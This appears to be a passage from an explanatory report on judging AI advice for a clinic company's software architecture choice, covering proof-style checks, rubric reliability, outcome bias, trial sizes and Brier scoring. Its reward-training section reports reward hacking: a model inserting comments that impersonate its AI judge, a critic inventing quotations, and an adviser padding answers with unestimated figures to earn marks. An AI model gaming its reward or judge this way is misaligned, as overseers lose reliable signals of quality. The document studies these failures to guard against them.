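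Splitting such a task can leave pieces that still require judgement. The clinic company can measure how its application performs on test machines, but somebody has to decide how closely the test resembles a Monday morning. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in their field.

The adviser's arguments can also depend on each other. Suppose the adviser gives three arguments for B, each with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If all three rely on the same sales forecast, that chance could be as high as 30 per cent, because a bad forecast could make them all wrong. A reviewer who approves the arguments one at a time might miss this. The company should therefore ask which assumptions the arguments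 share before treating them as separate support.

Such errors are less dangerous for the clinic company than for the researchers Bowkis and colleagues describe. In AI safety, a mistaken verdict could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it, whereas the company can run a crash test this week and change its design later.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* when a series of small checks can justify accepting an answer, for claims that are definitely true or false. The claim has to stay the same during the review. Each check needs a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. The reviewer must be able to carry out the checks reliably and have time for enough of them.

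Let *d* be the chance that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim, and *c* the chance that the person executes it correctly. If these figures hold in every round, then

chance that a false claim passes *n* checks ≤ (1 − *cd*)ⁿ

Suppose the adviser claims that B keeps all patient data in the country, and B has 40 connections that could carry that data abroad. If one connection breaks the rule, a random check has a 1 in 40 chance of picking it. With *c* at 0.9, the company would need 132 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the false claim below 5 per cent. Checking every connection twice would take only 80 checks and leave about a 1 per cent chance of missing the violation, if the engineer's mistakes were independent.

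Random checks are much more efficient when each one is likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a mathematical test for the product of two large tables of numbers, which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Running it correctly five times leaves at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong answer. The company could look for a similarly broad test, such as replaying a day's bookings and recording every place the data goes. More checks aren't always better, because each gives a tired engineer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

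Zhang and colleagues tested their method by simulating the dialogue with AI models on both sides rather than people, using questions with known answers and without the checks that their guarantees require. On one set of difficult science questions, when Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer without revision, the answer was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for the rest. On a harder set, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25 per cent of its right ones. A reviewer may therefore accept an answer just because it is too hard for them to judge.

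Their guarantees do not cover preferences or contested judgements. The method could help the clinic company verify where patient data goes, but the company cannot use it to verify that ease of change deserves a weight of 0.4.

### When review scores become training rewards

The clinic company uses scores to decide whether to accept advice, but an AI developer could also use them to train the adviser. The model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly, which researchers call reward hacking.

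Training on human approval will probably teach an adviser on tradeoffs to imitate balanced analysis. If the rubric gives full marks for a drawback with an estimated size, the adviser can earn them by writing that a night repair takes 90 minutes, even if nobody has estimated it. It can also add a paragraph in favour of the rejected option and a flip point to two decimal places. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of training to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, so the same reviewers would be poorly placed to notice that the advice had got worse.

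Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this kind of failure at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on maths problems using scores from a weaker AI judge, and used the known correct answers only for measurement. With the judge working alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

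The researchers then trained the same model as a critic too, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when they trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

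The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because only attacks earned a reward. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues controlled the length problem with limits of up to 150 words, but these limits could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

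They warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when a task involves value judgements. Tradeoffs create another difficulty because even the best design has real drawbacks, whereas a correct maths solution contains no error for an honest critic to find. A critic can always mention night repairs when arguing against B, or growth when arguing against A. The judge then has to decide whether the drawback matters enough to reject the advice, which again depends on the weights. In training, it would be safer to reward a critic for exposing false claims and missing consequences than for getting the recommendation rejected.

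A rubric gives the judge narrower questions, but its answers can vary from one reading to the next. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, tried to remove this noise from training. They had an AI judge apply each criterion to the same answer five times, then estimated how much of the variation in marks came from real differences between answers:

reliability = *B* / (*B* + *N* / *K*)

Here *B* is the variance between answers in their chance of passing, *N* is the variance from the judge's inconsistency on a single answer, and *K* is the number of repeated marks. The method keeps a criterion in the reward for that question if it has enough confidence that reliability is at least one half, or if there is too little evidence to decide. Otherwise it drops the criterion.

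Suppose half of an adviser's answers each have a 90 per cent chance of passing the criterion on drawbacks and the other half each have a 10 per cent chance. Then *B* is 0.16 and *N* is 0.09, so with five marks the reliability is 0.16/0.178, or 0.90. If the chances are instead 60 and 40 per cent, *B* falls to 0.01 and *N* rises to 0.24. The reliability is then only 0.17, so training on that criterion would mostly reward luck.

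More than 40 per cent of the training signals on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, were unstable. Filtering the signals raised the average score across five test sets in health, law, finance and other professional fields by 3.09 points for a small model and 3.66 for a larger one. These tests are closer to architecture advice than maths tests are, because they use expert-written rubrics instead of single right answers. The gains are still measured in rubric scores, but three human experts also agreed more often with the marks that remained after filtering.

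The filter can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge always passes advice with a paragraph headed "Drawbacks" and always fails advice without one, *N* is zero and the criterion looks perfectly reliable. Yin and colleagues also found that when the judge always chose its most probable wording, its marks were more stable but their agreement with experts fell by more than 15 per cent. A developer who uses this setting to make a reward steadier could therefore make the reward worse.

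Developers can guard against this by keeping some checks out of the reward, as Kenton and colleagues did with the correct maths answers. For tradeoff advice, these could include factual claims that engineers have tested, flip points that a program recalculates, and context-change pairs that the model was not trained on. If rubric scores keep rising while results on these checks get worse, the adviser is learning to score well with the judge without giving better advice.

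## What later results can and cannot show

Real results are harder to game than a judge's marks, because persuasive writing can raise the marks without shortening a night repair. But a single result is surprisingly weak evidence of how good the advice behind it was.

Suppose the clinic company builds Option B and patients can't book for a whole Monday morning. The advice may have been bad, but the outage could also have come from a rare hardware fault that happened to occur in the first month, a setting an engineer mistyped, or a hospital group that joined and sent far more traffic than anyone had forecast. Nobody can observe how Option A would have performed that morning, because the company never built it. A first year without outages is just as hard to interpret.

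Suppose projects succeed 70 per cent of the time with a good adviser and 60 per cent with a mediocre one, and the company thinks its adviser is equally likely to be either. After one success, the chance that it has the good adviser rises from 50 per cent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 54 per cent. After one failure, it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43 per cent. Neither result should change the company's opinion much.

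### Outcome bias

In practice, people change their opinions much more than that. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged decisions after learning how they had turned out. In one of them, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

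In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician knew more than the description stated. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles and told people to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the rejected option mattered too. People rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, news that another firm's single application had collapsed could make B look wiser.

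The bias can also lead people to trust the wrong person. In the last experiment, red cards won money. A classmate drew one card from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck for the second draw. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, since a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of reds. But among students who saw the classmate win twice, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

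These samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in a much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome and so had no earlier rating to repeat. The physician's decision averaged 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Only 44 participants thought the outcome shouldn't count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96). The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement, though. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a similar effect on ratings of how ethical a decision was.

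Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If an adviser had recommended B without giving reasons, a bad year would be one of the few clues to the quality of its thinking. A full decision record reduces the need for that clue. The company could ask the borrowed engineer to mark the record without telling her how the project went. Warning her about the bias probably wouldn't be enough, because several of Baron and Hershey's students showed it while believing they had ignored the outcome.

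### How many decisions a fair comparison needs

Luck averages out over many decisions. To find out whether an adviser improves results, a researcher could randomly assign some projects to receive its advice and others to go without, then compare the success rates. The approximate number of projects needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

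Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the advice. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the advice makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 60 to 70 per cent,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The study therefore needs about 706 projects in total. A company that made ten architecture decisions a year would take 70 years to collect them. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 60 to 90 per cent would take 29 projects in each group, while detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent would take nearly 1,500.

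A large software firm might have enough projects, but its managers would have to choose at random which teams got the advice, and agree beforehand on what counts as success for a payroll system, a game and a booking site. Projects that share engineers tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than the formula assumes. By the time the projects had run for a year or two, the firm would probably have replaced the adviser with a newer model.

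### Trials with real outcomes

Randomised trials of AI advice exist in fields where many people face similar decisions. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya. Some received a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the others received a business guide. To reduce noise, the researchers combined several measures of revenue and profit, and surveyed the owners three times before the trial began and four times afterwards.

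*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a later version of the paper, reports the final results. The assistant had no statistically significant effect on average, but it made businesses that were doing badly at the start perform nearly 10 per cent worse, and it may have improved the performance of those doing well by over 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. In the earlier version, Otis and colleagues describe weaker businesses as especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more. Stronger ones found more specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts.

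A trial in Kenyan clinics shows how hard it can be to detect a benefit even with thousands of cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 103 clinicians an AI assistant that commented on their notes during consultations. An expert panel rated the assisted clinicians' notes and treatment plans more highly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients and 2.0 per cent of the other clinicians' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the plausible range was from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

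The raw figures slightly favour working without the assistant, the adjusted ones favour using it, and neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a halving of the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a modest change in rarer events, such as deaths, could take over 100,000 patients. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, points out that many patients in primary care get better without much treatment, so good decisions can do little to improve the results.

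The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert, and considered its output mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent, which also made the results harder to interpret.

People can also follow advice whether or not it is good. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, where some patients had access to a chatbot. Each effect on clinical decisions went in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. This suggests that an adviser that tends to recommend separate services could push many companies towards them, including some that would do better with one application.

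None of these trials involved software architecture, and the models in the two Kenyan trials are now old. Splitting an application takes months, so a company can't try it briefly the way a shop owner can try a new price for a week. The business trial is still a reason for the clinic company to care who chooses among the adviser's suggestions. The clinical trial makes it doubtful that one company could detect better advice by counting outages.

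### Scoring predictions instead of projects

A project has one overall result, but the company can use it to test several predictions. When the adviser recommends B, the company can ask it what will happen, by what date and with what probability, then save the answers in the decision record.

Meteorologists faced a similar problem. They had argued for over half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure now known as the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, its usual form is

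score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the adviser gives a probability of 0.8 that response time will stay under a limit, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if that happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 0.5 every time always scores 0.25.

An adviser gets its best expected score by reporting the probability its evidence supports. Suppose that probability is 0.7. If the adviser says 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 0.9, its expected score is worse, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if it always said 0.5.

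Suppose the company decides on 1 February 2027 and plans to launch B on 1 June. The adviser could make these three predictions.

| Prediction | Probability | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 June to 30 November 2027, at least 95 per cent of booking requests between 8 and 9 a.m. on Mondays get a reply within half a second | 0.8 | Server logs |
| Over the same six months, the median night repair takes no more than 90 minutes | 0.7 | Repair log, if it has at least three night repairs |
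| The load reaches 600 requests a second by 1 February 2028 | 0.6 | Server logs |

If the replies are fast enough, the repairs take too long and the load arrives, the scores are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16. The average is 0.23, only slightly better than saying 0.5 each time. But three predictions are too few to judge the adviser. With these probabilities, the average could have ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 depending on the results.

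The company can learn more by pooling predictions from many decisions. Suppose the adviser makes 60 independent predictions, each with a probability of 0.8. If that probability is right, about 48 should come true, usually give or take six. If only 36 do, the adviser is almost certainly overconfident. Sixty predictions take far less time to collect than 706 projects, but the company can only use them to answer a narrower question. Predictions about the same project also aren't fully independent.

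### How a good score can mislead

If the company builds B, it can't score a prediction about how A would have performed in live use. An adviser could be accurate about B and far too pessimistic about A, and its record would look excellent even though it kept advising the company against the better design. This problem affects the load forecast less, because the company can check that forecast whichever design it builds.

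Easy predictions make an adviser look better than it is. An adviser that gives a probability of 0.99 that B will be running next Tuesday will probably score 0.0001, and nobody will have learned anything. Forecasters deal with this by comparing the score with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (adviser's average score / baseline's average score)

If 70 per cent of the company's past projects met their response limits, a baseline that always predicts 0.7 would score 0.21 on those projects. An adviser that averages 0.15 on the same questions has a skill of 0.29, and one that matches the baseline has a skill of zero. The overseer should also choose the questions, preferably from the scenarios that got the most votes.

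Advice can change the result it predicts. If the adviser warns that night repairs will be slow, the engineers may practise them and bring the median down to 40 minutes. The warning then scores worse even though it was useful. The opposite can happen with the load if the sales director reads the forecast of 600 and signs up more clinics because the new system can handle them. The company should record what people did in response to each prediction. Rewarding advisers for low scores may also encourage them to recommend whichever design is easiest to predict.

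Finally, an adviser can forecast everything correctly and still serve the wrong priorities. It might correctly predict 90-minute repairs every time, yet recommend B because it gives little weight to the night engineer's sleep.

### Trying both designs before choosing

Tests before the decision avoid some of these problems because the company can run them on both designs. Engineers can record a real Monday's bookings, replay them three times as fast against the current application and a small prototype of B, and compare response times. Both designs then handle the same traffic, which removes one source of luck.

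The company can score the adviser on these tests too. Suppose the adviser gives A a 0.1 chance of handling 600 requests a second and B a 0.95 chance, and both succeed. Its squared error is 0.81 for A and 0.0025 for B. If the company had built only B, it would not have seen the large error on A.

A prototype can also test how easily people can run a system. One engineer could plant the same fault in the current application and in a prototype with two or three services, and another could try to find it in each. The prototype would probably make B look easier to repair than it is, because the finished system would have more services. The engineer looking for the fault would also be awake and expecting one.

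Simulation is cheaper when a prototype would take too long. One of the simplest models treats the application as a single queue in which requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle:

average response time = 1 / (capacity − load)

If the application can handle 650 requests a second, this model gives response times of about 2 milliseconds at a load of 200, 20 milliseconds at 600 and 100 milliseconds at 640. Response times can therefore look fine for months and then deteriorate quickly as load grows, so a test at 200 requests a second is a poor guide to performance at 600. But the model assumes a steady average load, and on Monday mornings patients all try to book at once. A simulation using the company's own traffic records would be more realistic.

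Even an imperfect simulator can expose a bad prediction early. In Wang and colleagues' hardware benchmark, the simulator showed that one design would take over eight times as long as the model had predicted. The engineers could discard such a design without building it, but a simulator would not show them how hard B would be to maintain after two of the six engineers have left.

The company can estimate how much a load test is worth. Suppose B takes six extra engineer-months now, and A takes fifteen later if the load reaches 600 and the single application can't handle it. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the load reaches 600, and a 0.5 chance that the application can't handle that load. Without a load test, A takes 0.6 × 0.5 × 15 = 4.5 extra engineer-months on average, which is less than B's six, so the company would choose A.

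With a reliable test, the company would choose A if the application copes, with no extra work. If the application doesn't cope, A would take 0.6 × 15 = 9 extra engineer-months on average, so the company would choose B, which takes six. These two results are equally likely, so the average is three engineer-months. The test therefore saves 1.5 engineer-months on average, and a load test should take only a few days.
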